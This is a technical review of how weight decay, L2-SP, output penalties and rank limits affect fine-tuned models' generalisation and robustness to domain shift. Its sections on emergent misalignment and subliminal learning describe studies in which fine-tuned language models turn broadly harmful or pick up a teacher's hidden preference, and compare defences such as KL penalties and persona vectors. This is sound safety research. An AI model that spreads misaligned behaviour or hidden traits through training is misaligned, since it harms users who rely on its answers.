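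As they point out, a penalty strong enough to suppress the cue may also suppress what the network should learn. Their results on photographs of skin lesions, where many benign cases include a coloured patch, are consistent with this. The 2017 method raised worst-group accuracy from 51.7% to 63.0% but lowered accuracy averaged over the groups from 82.0% to 72.5%. By their measure, the network's gradients became insensitive to changes in both the masked and the unmasked parts of the image.

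Ghitu and colleagues' strictest new method limits how much the gradient on masked features can change anywhere within a given range of those features. On Decoy MNIST, its worst-group accuracy was 94.7% without weight decay, and adding decay made little difference. Its accuracy collapsed only when they removed all the masks, and no value of λ prevented this.

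## Does an L2 penalty control how a fine-tuned model generalises?

An L2 penalty limits how far fine-tuning moves a model's weights, but it doesn't determine which behaviours change. Ordinary weight decay pulls the weights towards zero and can erase what the model learned in pretraining. A penalty on the distance from the pretrained weights preserves more of it, but can still favour an unwanted change in behaviour if that change needs only a small movement of the weights.

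### Decay towards zero or towards the starting point

In a pretrained model, weights that the fine-tuning data don't support may hold something the model learned from a much larger dataset. If engineers use greyscale photographs to fine-tune a model that recognises colours, weight decay slowly removes its response to colour.

Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, proposed replacing the usual penalty with L2-SP, where SP stands for "starting point". With θ₀ for the pretrained weights, training minimises

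L(θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ₀‖².

A new output layer has no pretrained values, so it gets an ordinary L2 penalty.

Suppose the loss along one direction is ½h(w − w\*)², where w\* is the value that fits the fine-tuning data best and h measures how strongly the data determine it. L2-SP then gives a weighted average of the new and the old value:

w = (h w\* + λ w₀) / (h + λ).

Ordinary L2 gives the same formula with w₀ = 0. The table shows the final weight if the pretrained value is 1, the best new value is 2 and λ is 0.1.

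| Direction in the fine-tuning data | h | No penalty | L2 | L2-SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 1 | 2.00 | 1.82 | 1.91 |
| Weak | 0.01 | 2.00 | 0.18 | 1.09 |
| Absent | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Gradient descent without a penalty also keeps the pretrained value in an absent direction. The advantage of L2-SP is therefore in the weak directions, where training without the penalty would change a weight based on little evidence.

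Li and colleagues compared L2 and L2-SP on ResNets pretrained on ImageNet or on Places 365, a dataset of scene images. After fine-tuning, they restored the original output layer and measured how much accuracy the network had lost on its original task.

| New task | New-task accuracy, L2 | New-task accuracy, L2-SP | Points lost on old task, L2 | Points lost on old task, L2-SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
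| Indoor scenes | 79.6% | 84.2% | 24.1 | 5.3 |
| Dog breeds | 81.4% | 85.1% | 14.1 | 4.7 |
| Objects, 30 images per class | 81.5% | 83.5% | 15.4 | 4.2 |
| Objects, 60 images per class | 85.3% | 86.4% | 16.9 | 3.6 |

They don't report old-task accuracy without any penalty, so the table doesn't show how much of the loss under L2 came from decay and how much from fitting the new task. Decay could have contributed a lot. They used SGD with a momentum of 0.9, which makes the effective learning rate about ten times the nominal one. At a nominal starting rate of 0.01 and λ = 0.01, the value they used for the output layer, decay would shrink an unused weight to about 0.2% of its pretrained value over their 9,000 steps. (In a short fine-tune with AdamW at common settings, it would hardly change the weight.)

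The pretrained weights are a good reference point only if the old task resembles the new one. *Non-binary deep transfer learning for image classification* (2021) reports that L2-SP did worse than ordinary L2 on datasets chosen to be unlike ImageNet.

### Does staying close preserve accuracy after a shift?

Tian, Huang and Kira (2024), in *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, tested L2-SP under domain shift. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with text, on DomainNet, a set of images of 345 kinds of object in six styles. They trained each model on one style and tested it on the other five. Averaged over the six choices of training style, L2-SP reduced the distance from the pretrained weights by 37% compared with AdamW, but accuracy on the other styles was about the same (30.6% against 30.9%).

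Their explanation is that L2-SP holds back every layer at every step, so a λ large enough to matter also prevents the model from fitting the new data. Their alternative, Selective Projection Decay (SPD), acts on a layer only under a certain condition. Let g be the layer's gradient, θ its weights before the step and θ̃ its weights after an ordinary Adam step. SPD acts if g·(θ − θ₀) is positive, which means that following the current gradient would take the layer back towards its pretrained weights. The correction is

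θ ← θ̃ − λr(θ̃ − θ₀),

where r is the share of the layer's new distance from θ₀ that the latest step added, or zero if the distance shrank. For example, if a step takes a layer from a distance of 1.00 to 1.02, λ = 1 returns it to 1.00 and λ = 2 to about 0.98. SPD thus mainly corrects steps in which Adam's momentum carries a layer outwards although the current gradient points back.

SPD raised average accuracy on the other styles to 36.9%. Tian and colleagues also varied λ for models fine-tuned on clip art and tested on four other styles:

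| Method | Distance from pretrained weights | Accuracy on clip art | Accuracy on other styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.59 | 79.9% | 41.3% |
| L2-SP, λ = 0.001 | 0.34 | 78.9% | 41.1% |
| L2-SP, λ = 0.01 | 0.14 | 69.7% | 37.2% |
| L2-SP, λ = 0.1 | 0.03 | 27.3% | 14.9% |
| SPD, λ = 1.5 | 0.34 | 80.7% | 45.3% |

With L2-SP at λ = 0.001 and SPD at λ = 1.5, the weights ended equally far from their starting point, but SPD was 4 points more accurate on the other styles. So it matters which weights move, and the sum of squared changes doesn't measure that.

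On ImageNet, CLIP's average accuracy on four shifted test sets was 48.6% before fine-tuning, 46.0% after plain fine-tuning, 46.1% with L2-SP and 50.1% with SPD. (The paper gives 47.0% for plain fine-tuning, but its four scores average 46.0%.) WiSE-FT, a simpler method, fine-tunes without restriction and then averages the new weights with the pretrained ones. It reached 55.8% on the shifted sets, but its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images was 80.9%, compared with 83.7% for plain fine-tuning. WiSE-FT moves all layers back by the same proportion, so uniform shrinkage isn't harmful in itself. L2-SP may do worse because it interferes while the model is still learning.

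L2-SP did help in another test, where a network labelled every pixel of an image. It raised the network's score on images with fog, blur, noise or changed brightness from 44.0 to 56.7, compared with 60.1 for SPD. But it also raised the score on clean images, from 66.0 to 73.5, so some of the gain probably reflects a better model overall.

*Directional Gradient Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (Huang, Tian and colleagues, 2025), a successor from the same group, gives clearer evidence that L2-SP can protect against a shift. The group fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on DomainNet photographs. L2-SP raised average accuracy on four other styles from 34.5% to 36.2%, while accuracy on photographs fell slightly, from 82.0% to 81.5%. Their method, DiGraP, reached 38.0% on the other styles and 82.2% on photographs. It removes part of the gradient step that would take a layer further from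 its pretrained weights, which amounts to L2-SP with a different λ for each layer and step.

According to its equations, DiGraP acts when the gradient step points away from the pretrained weights, which is the opposite of SPD's condition. Both methods did better than L2-SP, so their gains are hard to attribute to either rule for choosing layers. Leaving some layers unconstrained at any given time may be enough to improve on L2-SP.

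Staying close to the pretrained weights is also a poor aim if the pretrained model does badly on the shifted data. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about images, with low-rank adapters. Its average accuracy on nine shifted sets of questions rose from 37.2% to 62.6%. Averaging the fine-tuned weights with the pretrained ones lowered accuracy to 53.5%, while DiGraP did slightly better than plain fine-tuning, at 63.5%.

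Ordinary weight decay also has a different effect on adapters. The pretrained weights stay fixed and the adapter adds a change that starts at zero, so decay on the adapter pulls the model back towards its pretrained state. Tian and colleagues therefore treat ordinary AdamW decay on adapters as L2-SP. The match is only approximate because an L2 penalty on two multiplied matrices tends to act like a nuclear-norm penalty on their product, as it does in attention layers.

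### Penalties on weights, activations and outputs

Engineers can also penalise changes in a model's activations or outputs relative to the pretrained model. Unlike a penalty on the weights, this requires choosing inputs on which to compare the two models.

Like logit regularisation, an output penalty on a linear model acts on each direction in proportion to the variance of the chosen data along it. Changing the weights along a direction in which those data never vary does not increase the penalty. An output penalty can therefore protect behaviour on the chosen inputs, but it may miss changes that appear only on other inputs.

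Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, compared such penalties on three versions of CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet. LDIFS penalises the squared change in the activations. Their own method, FRR-FT, penalises the change in the outputs on randomly altered training images. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images, then the average on shifted versions of ImageNet.

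| Method | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 63.3 / 49.8 | 68.3 / 59.4 | 59.8 / 43.6 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 76.2 / 45.4 | 81.3 / 54.1 | 76.2 / 41.6 |
| Weights (L2-SP) | 77.6 / 47.5 | 75.5 / 62.4 | 64.4 / 42.4 |
| Activations (LDIFS) | 77.3 / 50.1 | 81.4 / 60.5 | 76.4 / 41.7 |
| Outputs (FRR-FT) | 79.0 / 52.2 | 83.3 / 63.0 | 76.9 / 46.3 |

L2-SP improved accuracy on shifted images for all three networks, but for two of them it lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 6 to 12 points. FRR-FT improved accuracy on both kinds of image. One of its terms keeps the network's outputs close to the pretrained ones, and a second encourages the same prediction for an image and its altered copy, so staying close to the pretrained outputs isn't the only cause of its gains. On ViT-B/32, the first term alone brought accuracy on shifted images back to about the pretrained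 level.

The training recipe included ordinary weight decay of 0.1, but plain fine-tuning still lowered accuracy on shifted images in every network. With that schedule, decay would have shrunk an unused weight by only about 7%.

On iWildCam, where CLIP did very badly before fine-tuning, L2-SP raised the accuracy of ViT-B/32 by 8.8 points at both familiar and new camera locations. Penalising distance from the starting weights can evidently reduce overfitting even when those weights perform poorly.

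### When the broad change has the smaller norm

Fine-tuning a language model on harmful examples from one field can make it behave harmfully in many others, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) studied why this happens by fine-tuning a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers, such as praise for dictators or plans for world domination, to about 40% of general questions.

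As in the bracket experiment, more than one rule fits the training data. The model could give bad advice only on medical questions, or give harmful answers to everything. To obtain the narrow rule, Soligo and colleagues added a penalty on the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' predictions on advice in other fields, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

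They then compared the two solutions using rank-1 adapters, rank-32 adapters and a single vector added to the activations of one layer. They scaled each trained change up and down and measured the training loss at each size. The broad solution typically reached a lower minimum loss than the narrow one, and did so at a smaller norm. Random noise in the weights harmed the narrow solution more. When they removed the KL penalty and continued training, the narrow model reverted to the broad solution.

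One possible reason is that the narrow rule requires the model to judge whether a question is medical. Whenever it is unsure, it has to give some probability to good advice, which raises the training loss. A model that gives bad advice everywhere doesn't need to make this judgement.

These measurements imply that a norm penalty would not favour the narrow solution. Let L be the training loss and n the norm of the change. If both are smaller for the broad solution, then

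L_broad + (λ/2) n²_broad < L_narrow + (λ/2) n²_narrow

for every λ of zero or more, and raising λ widens the gap. This is an inference from two trained solutions, not an experiment on weight decay. Training with a penalty could find a third solution, and a strong enough penalty would prevent both kinds of misalignment by keeping the model from learning anything.

The broad solution required a smaller change to the weights than the other solution, but its outputs had about twice the KL divergence from the original model's, on both medical and general questions. A penalty on changes to the outputs can therefore discourage the broad solution even when a penalty on changes to the weights favours it.

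If strong weight decay did reduce misalignment, it might just be because the model had learned less. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that broad misalignment usually increased as training loss fell. They tried several learning-rate schedules on a model trained to give risky financial advice, but none produced a clearly better-aligned model at an equal or lower loss. A fair test of weight decay would need to compare models at the same training loss.

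Existing experiments with default decay are weak evidence on this question. The recipe in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) uses AdamW with λ = 0.01 for one pass through 4,100 examples. At its learning rate, decay would shrink an unused adapter weight by only about 0.01% over the whole run. The phenomenon also depends on details of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to reverse misalignment almost at once, largely because the good and bad responses differed in length.

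### Strong decay and hidden preferences

Strong weight decay on adapters can help an unintended trait spread to unrelated topics. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, tested this with subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's preference from seemingly unrelated data. They instructed a "teacher" model to love cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned "students", copies of the same original model, only on these sequences. Some students began to name the cat as their favourite animal.

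With 10,000 examples, students with rank-256 adapters barely acquired the preference. When Feng and colleagues added L2 decay to the adapter weights, these students acquired it about as strongly as students with rank-8 adapters and no penalty, or more strongly. An L1 penalty, which shrinks each weight by a fixed amount, had a similar effect. The researchers suggest that the preference corresponds to a simple change in the student, which a restricted model can use to fit the data, whereas an unrestricted model can memorise individual sequences.

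The researchers used λ values of 10, 100 and 1,000, far above the usual 0.1. Depending on the learning rate, each step shrank the adapter weights by 0.05% to 20%. They also chose the settings that produced the strongest transfer. Their result shows that strong decay can spread a trait beyond the training data, but not that ordinary decay usually does.

Full fine-tuning gave a weaker result. In a related test, the teacher answered ordinary instructions, and the researchers removed answers that revealed its preference. L1 and L2 penalties on the distance from the pretrained weights strengthened the transfer of that preference only slightly.

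Penalising changes in outputs does not always protect against this either. In a third test, the students learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with a coefficient controlling how close their outputs stayed to the original model's. Raising this coefficient from 0.04 to 0.16 strengthened the hidden preference. This penalty applies to the training examples, whereas Soligo and colleagues applied theirs to other topics.

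### Defences during fine-tuning

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared several defences but did not test a penalty on the weights. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, on four datasets: insecure code and bad legal, medical and security advice. Their KL penalty keeps the model's outputs on the fine-tuning data close to the original model's, and LDIFS does the same for the activations.

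Another defence adds a persona vector during training. This vector is the average difference in activations between a model instructed to be evil and one instructed to be helpful. Adding it supplies the evil trait, so the weights don't need to change to produce it, and engineers leave the vector out when they use the model. The remaining defences mix in harmless examples equal to 5% of the fine-tuning data, chosen either at random or because misaligned models predict them much worse than the original model does.

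The table gives averages over the four datasets, in per cent. An ideal defence would lower the first column but not the second, which shows whether the model still learns what is in its training data.

| Defence | Misaligned answers, general questions | Misaligned answers, training topic | Incoherent answers, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 35.7 | 18.1 |
| KL penalty on outputs | 1.6 | 19.2 | 1.3 |
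| L2 penalty on activations (LDIFS) | 18.8 | 36.0 | 17.8 |
| Persona vector | 0.8 | 22.8 | 4.1 |
| Random harmless examples | 2.2 | 35.5 | 18.5 |
| Selected harmless examples | 1.0 | 36.3 | 13.4 |

The activation penalty had almost no effect on anything, including how well the model learned its training topic. It may have been too weak, so this result doesn't rule out activation penalties in general. Each score comes from a single training run.

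The KL penalty nearly eliminated broad misalignment but also roughly halved misalignment on the training topic, as expected when the penalty applies to the examples the model is supposed to learn. The penalty also stopped the model from learning a harmless task, arithmetic in which the symbols had swapped meanings. Accuracy stayed at 0% to 1%, compared with 30% to 38% under ordinary fine-tuning. But the penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese. Soligo and colleagues applied their KL penalty to other topics instead, and their model still learned to give bad medical advice.

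Persona vectors had a different weakness, which appeared when Kaczér and colleagues trained a smaller model to solve mathematics problems by reinforcement learning. Training without a persona vector raised the model's accuracy from 66% to 91%, but adding the vector at the strength used in the table made accuracy fall to 38%.

Adding harmless examples to the training data preserved learning best, but the two groups got different results on how many are needed. Soligo and colleagues mixed bad medical advice with good advice in other fields, and the model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad. Kaczér and colleagues added 5% harmless examples and cut broad misalignment by roughly 90%. They used general instructions instead of advice, and different models and adapters, so the type of example may matter as much as the number.

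In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), tuning the weight decay strength λ changed the loss on the new task only slightly and inconsistently, while mixing in generic pretraining data significantly reduced how much the model forgot.

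## Is lower rank itself an advantage under domain shift?

Lower rank helps under domain shift if the strongest patterns in the training data remain reliable. If the strongest pattern is a misleading cue, lower rank makes the network depend on it more. The argument for relying on weight decay assumes the first case, because its third step is that a network with few directions will use them for what different domains share.

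### Weight rank and feature rank

Most research on this question measures the rank of features, not of weights. Features here are the activations of one layer, usually the last before the output layer. If each row of a matrix holds one example's features, the rank of the matrix is the number of independent directions in which the features vary.

Features can have low rank even when the weights do not. The weight matrix diag(4, 1) has rank 2, but if the second coordinate of every training input is zero, all its outputs lie on one line. If a shifted input has a non-zero second coordinate, its output falls off that line. Low-rank features on the training data therefore don't show that the network will discard other input directions.

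Low-rank weights discard directions for every input, but the next non-linear function can raise the rank of the features. For example, the outputs (1, −1) and (−1, 1) lie on one line through the origin, but ReLU turns them into (1, 0) and (0, 1), which don't. Weight decay acts on the weights, so results about features test the third step only indirectly.

### Few stable features and many unstable ones

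*Domain Generalization with Nuclear Norm Regularization* (Shi, Ming and colleagues, 2022) proposes adding the nuclear norm of the features to the training loss, which encourages the features to span few directions. The paper assumes that environmental features, such as image style or background, correlate less with the label than features of the object itself do. A network that has to fit the labels with few directions should then drop the environmental features first.

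*Domain Generalization via Nuclear Norm Regularization* (2023), the longer version of their work, proves this for a linear model with r stable features and many environmental ones. Each feature is multiplied by the label (+1 or −1), so a positive value is evidence for the right answer. A stable feature is then spread evenly between 0 and 1. An environmental feature lies between 0 and 1 with probability ½ + γ and between −1 and 0 otherwise, so its average is γ, which is less than the stable feature's average of ½. After the shift, the environmental feature's average is −γ.

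An L2 penalty gives every stable feature the same weight α and every environmental feature the same positive weight β, and α/β is less than 3/(4γ). A rank limit in this model instead restricts how many features can have non-zero weight. If the limit is at most r, only stable features get non-zero weight.

If there are 100 stable features and 700 environmental ones, and γ = 0.4, then α/β is below 1.875. With β = 1, the stable features add less than 94 to the score on average, while the environmental features add 280 before the shift and subtract 280 after it. By the theorem, the L2 solution's accuracy after the shift is at most e^(−r/10), which is less than 0.01% here. The rank-limited model is always right, because a stable feature never points to the wrong answer.

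The theorem requires an L2 penalty whose coefficient λ exceeds a constant times √r/e^(√r/5). For r = 100 that expression is 1.35, so λ must be far above ordinary values unless the constant is tiny. Someone must also choose a rank limit no larger than the number of stable features. Most importantly, the theorem assumes that each environmental feature is a weaker predictor than each stable one.

Shi and colleagues also tested the nuclear-norm penalty on five DomainBed datasets, using a pretrained ResNet-50. They added it to ordinary training and to SWAD, a method that averages the weights from many training steps. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the left-out domain.

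| Dataset | Ordinary | Ordinary + nuclear norm | SWAD | SWAD + nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 77.5 | 78.3 | 79.1 | 79.8 |
| PACS | 85.5 | 85.6 | 88.1 | 88.5 |
| OfficeHome | 66.5 | 68.1 | 70.6 | 71.3 |
| Terra Incognita | 46.1 | 49.6 | 50.0 | 52.2 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 | 43.4 | 46.5 | 47.1 |
| Average | 63.3 | 65.0 | 66.9 | 67.8 |

The gains are consistent but mostly small. The scores without the penalty come from earlier publications, so other differences between the experiments may have contributed to the gains. The comparison doesn't include a separately tuned L2 penalty, so the claim that the method beats weight decay depends on the linear model.

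Low rank may not be the reason for the gains either. On three of the datasets, SWAD alone averaged 71.2%, and adding the nuclear-norm penalty raised this to 71.8%. MIRO, which keeps the fine-tuned model close to the pretrained one, reached 71.7%. As Shi and colleagues strengthened the nuclear-norm penalty, the stable rank of the features kept falling, but accuracy on the new domain rose and then fell. They suggest that a strong penalty also removes features that are stable across domains.

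### A direct comparison with L2

*Elastic Representation* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares feature penalties with an L2 penalty on the last layer's weights. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Penalty | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| None (from earlier studies) | 70.0 | 45.0 |
| L2 on last-layer weights | 78.9 | 44.8 |
| Squared Frobenius norm of features | 78.0 | 43.9 |
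| Nuclear norm of features | 78.8 | 44.1 |
| Both norms of features | 79.8 | 52.6 |

The nuclear norm alone did no better than L2. The squared Frobenius norm doesn't favour low rank, yet it gave nearly the same gain on Waterbirds, so keeping the features small seems to be enough. Average accuracy on Waterbirds was lower with all four penalties, at about 89% to 90% compared with 97%. None of the methods needs group labels in its loss, but Wen and colleagues used those labels to decide when to stop training.

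The combination did best on both datasets. Wen and colleagues explain that a nuclear norm tends to keep only one of several correlated features. In one Waterbirds photograph, the network trained with the nuclear norm alone used mainly the bird's head, while the one trained with both norms also used the wing. A network that relies only on the head may fail when the head is hidden.

They show the effect in linear regression, where the sum of absolute weights plays the role of the nuclear norm. Suppose two useful features have a correlation of 0.8, and their unpenalised weights are 0.2 and 0.8. By their formula, a penalty on absolute weights removes the weaker feature once its strength reaches 0.36. Adding an L2 penalty of strength 1 raises that threshold to 0.76, so L2 is useful in this case because it counteracts the push towards low rank.

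The drawback is that L2 preserves spurious cues as well as stable ones. In a simulation, a penalty on absolute weights (L1) set 68% of the spurious weights and 49% of the stable ones to zero. Adding L2 reduced these shares to 56% and 35%. The mean squared error on a new domain was 63.9 without a penalty, 12.8 with L1, 13.6 with L2 and 11.8 with both. L2 alone gave nearly all the improvement, but most of it probably came from reduced overfitting, since error on familiar data also fell sharply.

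### When the cue is the strongest direction

Park, Jung and colleagues (2022), in *Self-supervised debiasing using low rank regularization*, found that low rank can be a sign that a network depends on a cue. They trained networks on handwritten digits in which most examples of a digit had the same colour. The higher that share was, the lower the effective rank of the features. They found a similar pattern in photographs when the cue was the type of corruption, such as blur. This makes sense, because a network needs fewer directions to recognise ten colours than to recognise ten shapes in many handwriting styles.

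To test whether low rank also strengthens the dependence, they added a term that rewards correlation between features:

−Σ C²ᵢⱼ, over all i ≠ j,

where Cᵢⱼ is the correlation between features i and j across a batch. Minimising this makes the features redundant and so lowers their effective rank. On coloured digits, corrupted photographs and Waterbirds, accuracy on examples that contradict the cue fell quickly as the term got stronger, while accuracy on examples that agree with it held up much better.

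One of their datasets has two background cues. The colour of the left half matches the digit in 99% of training images, and the colour of the right half matches it in 95%. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Left colour | Right colour | Ordinary training | With low-rank term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | Agrees | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Agrees | Contradicts | 96.6 | 41.6 |
| Contradicts | Agrees | 29.3 | 8.7 |
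| Contradicts | Contradicts | 7.6 | 6.1 |

Park and colleagues also trained a decoder to reconstruct images from the features. After ordinary training on coloured digits, the decoder recovered both the digit and the colour. When the low-rank term was added to training, the reconstructed digit was blurred and often turned into the one that usually has that colour. The features had lost information about shape, which is the opposite of what the third step predicts.

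The low-rank term does prevent some memorisation. An ordinary network misclassified only 20% of the coloured training digits that contradicted the cue, because it had memorised the rest, while the low-rank network misclassified 96%. Park and colleagues therefore train a low-rank network first, treat its errors as likely exceptions to the cue, and give those examples 50 times the weight when training a second network. On the dataset with two cues, the second network's accuracy averaged 73.6% over the four groups, compared with 58.4% for ordinary training.

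On Waterbirds, Park's low-rank penalty hurt rare groups and Wen's helped. These results may not conflict, because Wen's penalty, the nuclear norm, also makes the features smaller. Park's penalty acts on correlations, which don't depend on the size of the features, so it is closer to a test of low rank by itself. It is also an extreme test, since it pushes all the features towards a single direction, which ordinary weight decay is unlikely to do.

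### Features that fit only the training classes

Low rank can also be harmful when no cue is involved. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the features of each layer of a network. For VGG-19 trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the probe on layer 7 already reached 98% of the network's final accuracy. The later layers, which the paper calls the tunnel, mainly compressed the features, reducing them to about ten directions.

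They then trained probes to recognise ten new classes from CIFAR-100, leaving the network unchanged. Accuracy was usually highest just before the tunnel and fell with the rank of the features. Directions that don't help separate the original ten classes may be essential for separating new ones.

Weight decay is unlikely to be the main cause of this compression. In VGG-19, the rank of the deeper layers' features fell to near the number of classes within the first 75 training steps. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay coefficient of 0.0005, decay would shrink an unused weight by only 0.4% in that time.

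Harun, Lee and colleagues found in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (2024) that the tunnel is also much weaker in many networks. For 64 networks, they divided the accuracy of a probe on the last layer before the output by the accuracy of a probe on the best layer. This ratio, averaged over eight new datasets, was below 80% for 39 networks and at least 95% for four. Training on randomly cropped and flipped images raised the overall average from 64% to 78%. More classes and higher image resolution also helped. Of eight widely used networks pretrained on the full ImageNet dataset, only the two ResNet-50s had tunnels, and both were weak.

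*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) compared networks that all did well on CIFAR-10 but differed in learning rate, λ, optimiser and architecture. It measured the effective dimension of each class, roughly the number of directions of feature variation that matter for telling classes apart. Networks with a lower effective dimension generally did worse when a probe had to recognise new classes. Numerical rank, the count of singular values above a threshold, also predicted this, but less consistently.

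They also compared two published sets of weights for each of several ImageNet architectures. For the 14 architectures where their measures favoured one set, the favoured set did better in 73% of comparisons on new datasets. Choosing the set with higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time.

However, recognising new classes differs from most domain shift because the probe, like a fine-tuned model, learns from labelled examples. When Chou and colleagues corrupted the CIFAR-10 test images by adding noise, altering brightness and making similar changes, the relation with dimension no longer held. Accuracy on ordinary images was the best predictor, but it was not always reliable. The tunnel effect is therefore strong evidence against compressing features that engineers want to reuse for new tasks, but weak evidence about a classifier that keeps its old labels.

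Compression helps when the goal is to detect unfamiliar inputs. In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) built networks with a compressed part for detecting new classes and a spread-out part for learning them. When set to accept 95% of familiar images, the detector in VGG-17 wrongly accepted 65% of images from new classes using the compressed features, compared with 88% using the spread-out ones.

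The spread-out features were better for learning new classes, with an error of 41.9% compared with 66.4% for the compressed ones and 49.5% for an ordinary VGG-17. But the improvement over the ordinary network depended heavily on the type of normalisation layer. With batch normalisation, the researchers' own design had an error of 52.0%, so less compression alone doesn't explain the improvement.

Training for more varied features is not a general solution. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* reports that this training overcame spurious correlations in simple settings. In language modelling, however, ensembles of models trained to differ from each other did no better on out-of-distribution text than ordinary random ensembles.

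### The strongest direction decides

A small example shows how both sides can be right. Suppose a classifier has three feature directions, for shape, background and lighting. Each predicts one of two labels, and their errors are independent given the label. Only shape has a stable relationship with the label across domains. A rank limit of one keeps the feature that predicts the label best in training. Without the limit, a very strong L2 penalty gives each feature a weight proportional to its correlation with the label. With the numbers below, those weights are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, so any two features that agree outweigh the third.

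The table gives accuracy before and after a shift.

| | Shape is strongest | Background is strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Shape alone | 95% → 95% | 80% → 80% |
| Background alone | 80% → 20% | 95% → 5% |
| Lighting alone | 70% → 30% | 70% → 30% |
| All three, strong L2 | 92% → 42% | 92% → 27% |
| Rank limit of one | 95% → 95% | 95% → 5% |

The rank limit raises accuracy after the shift from 42% to 95% if shape is the strongest feature, as in the model of Shi and colleagues, but lowers it from 27% to 5% if background is strongest, as in Park's experiments. The two cases have identical accuracies before the shift. If the new task is to tell day from night, the rank limit has removed the lighting feature the task needs, much as a tunnel does.

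When weight decay acts as a nuclear-norm penalty on a product of matrices, it also keeps the directions with the strongest correlations in the training data, so the same two outcomes are possible.

Effective rank falls both when a network drops background features and when it relies on colour alone, so a practitioner can't distinguish these cases by its value. Training data from several domains are more informative, because one can measure how well each of the strongest feature directions in an ordinarily trained network predicts the label in each domain. Limiting the rank is more likely to help if these directions predict the label about equally well in every domain, and is risky if their correlation with the label varies a lot or changes sign. Practitioners can test this directly by leaving out one domain at a time while varying the strength of the penalty.

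A practitioner who has only one training domain and suspects a particular cue can collect labelled examples that contradict it. If accuracy on those examples drops as the rank penalty increases, while accuracy on the others holds steady, the penalty is increasing the model's reliance on the cue. For a task with new classes, a small labelled sample is enough to train probes on several layers and see whether the later layers have lost useful information. None of these checks on the training domains will reveal a cue that is equally reliable in all of them and fails only after the shift.

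## Do explicit subspace constraints add anything to weight decay?

An explicit subspace constraint adds to weight decay when it removes a direction that helps fit the training data but not the shifted data. If it removes only directions that barely help fit the training data, weight decay can have most of the same effect. Few experiments test this directly, because most studies of subspace methods don't vary weight decay.

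### What each operation does

Weight decay gradually shrinks the weights in every direction, whereas a constraint that removes chosen directions is equivalent to an L2 penalty that is infinitely strong in those directions and zero elsewhere. Someone has to choose those directions, and more training data can't correct a wrong choice.

A small regression example shows when the two operations overlap. Suppose a training set has 100 examples, with three uncorrelated features and label noise of variance 1.

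- The core feature has variance 1 and a coefficient of 1, both before and after the shift.
- The cue has variance 1 and a coefficient of 1 in training, but its coefficient is 0 after the shift.
- The weak feature is irrelevant to the label. Its variance is 0.01 in training and 1 after the shift.

The table gives the expected squared error after the shift, leaving out the label noise.

| Feature removed by the constraint | No L2 penalty | λ = 0.1 |
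|---|---|---|
| None | 2.02 | 0.86 |
| Weak feature | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Cue | 1.01 | 0.02 |
| Core feature | 3.01 | 1.84 |

A constraint that removes the weak feature halves the error without the penalty but makes almost no difference with it, because the penalty has already shrunk that feature's weight by 91%. With the penalty, removing the cue still lowers the error from 0.86 to 0.02, because the penalty leaves 91% of the cue's weight in place. Removing the core feature by mistake makes the error much larger with or without the penalty.

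The first row and any other row form a two-by-two experiment, with decay off or on and the constraint off or on. Decay and the constraint are complementary if combining them works better than using either alone. The constraint is redundant if adding it to decay changes nothing, even if it helps without decay. An experiment that tests decay and the constraint only separately can't distinguish these cases.

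The four results also show whether one method changes the effect of the other. For example, a strong L2 penalty was harmful on Waterbirds without group DRO but helpful with it.

### Limiting the rank of an update

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is the standard way to train low-rank adapters. It freezes a pretrained matrix W and learns a change

Δ = γAB,

where A has r columns, B has r rows and γ is a fixed scale. Δ therefore has rank at most r. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and r = 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the original 16.8 million.

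LoRA's rank r limits the number of directions in which the weights can change, but the training data determine which directions those are. LoRA therefore can't rule out an unwanted change that needs only one direction. For example, rank-1 adapters were enough to produce the broad misalignment that Soligo and colleagues studied.

*LoRA Training in the NTK Regime has No Spurious Local Minima* (2024) notes that weight decay on A and B acts as a nuclear-norm penalty on their product. The penalty on Δ itself has strength λ/γ, so a larger scale γ weakens it.

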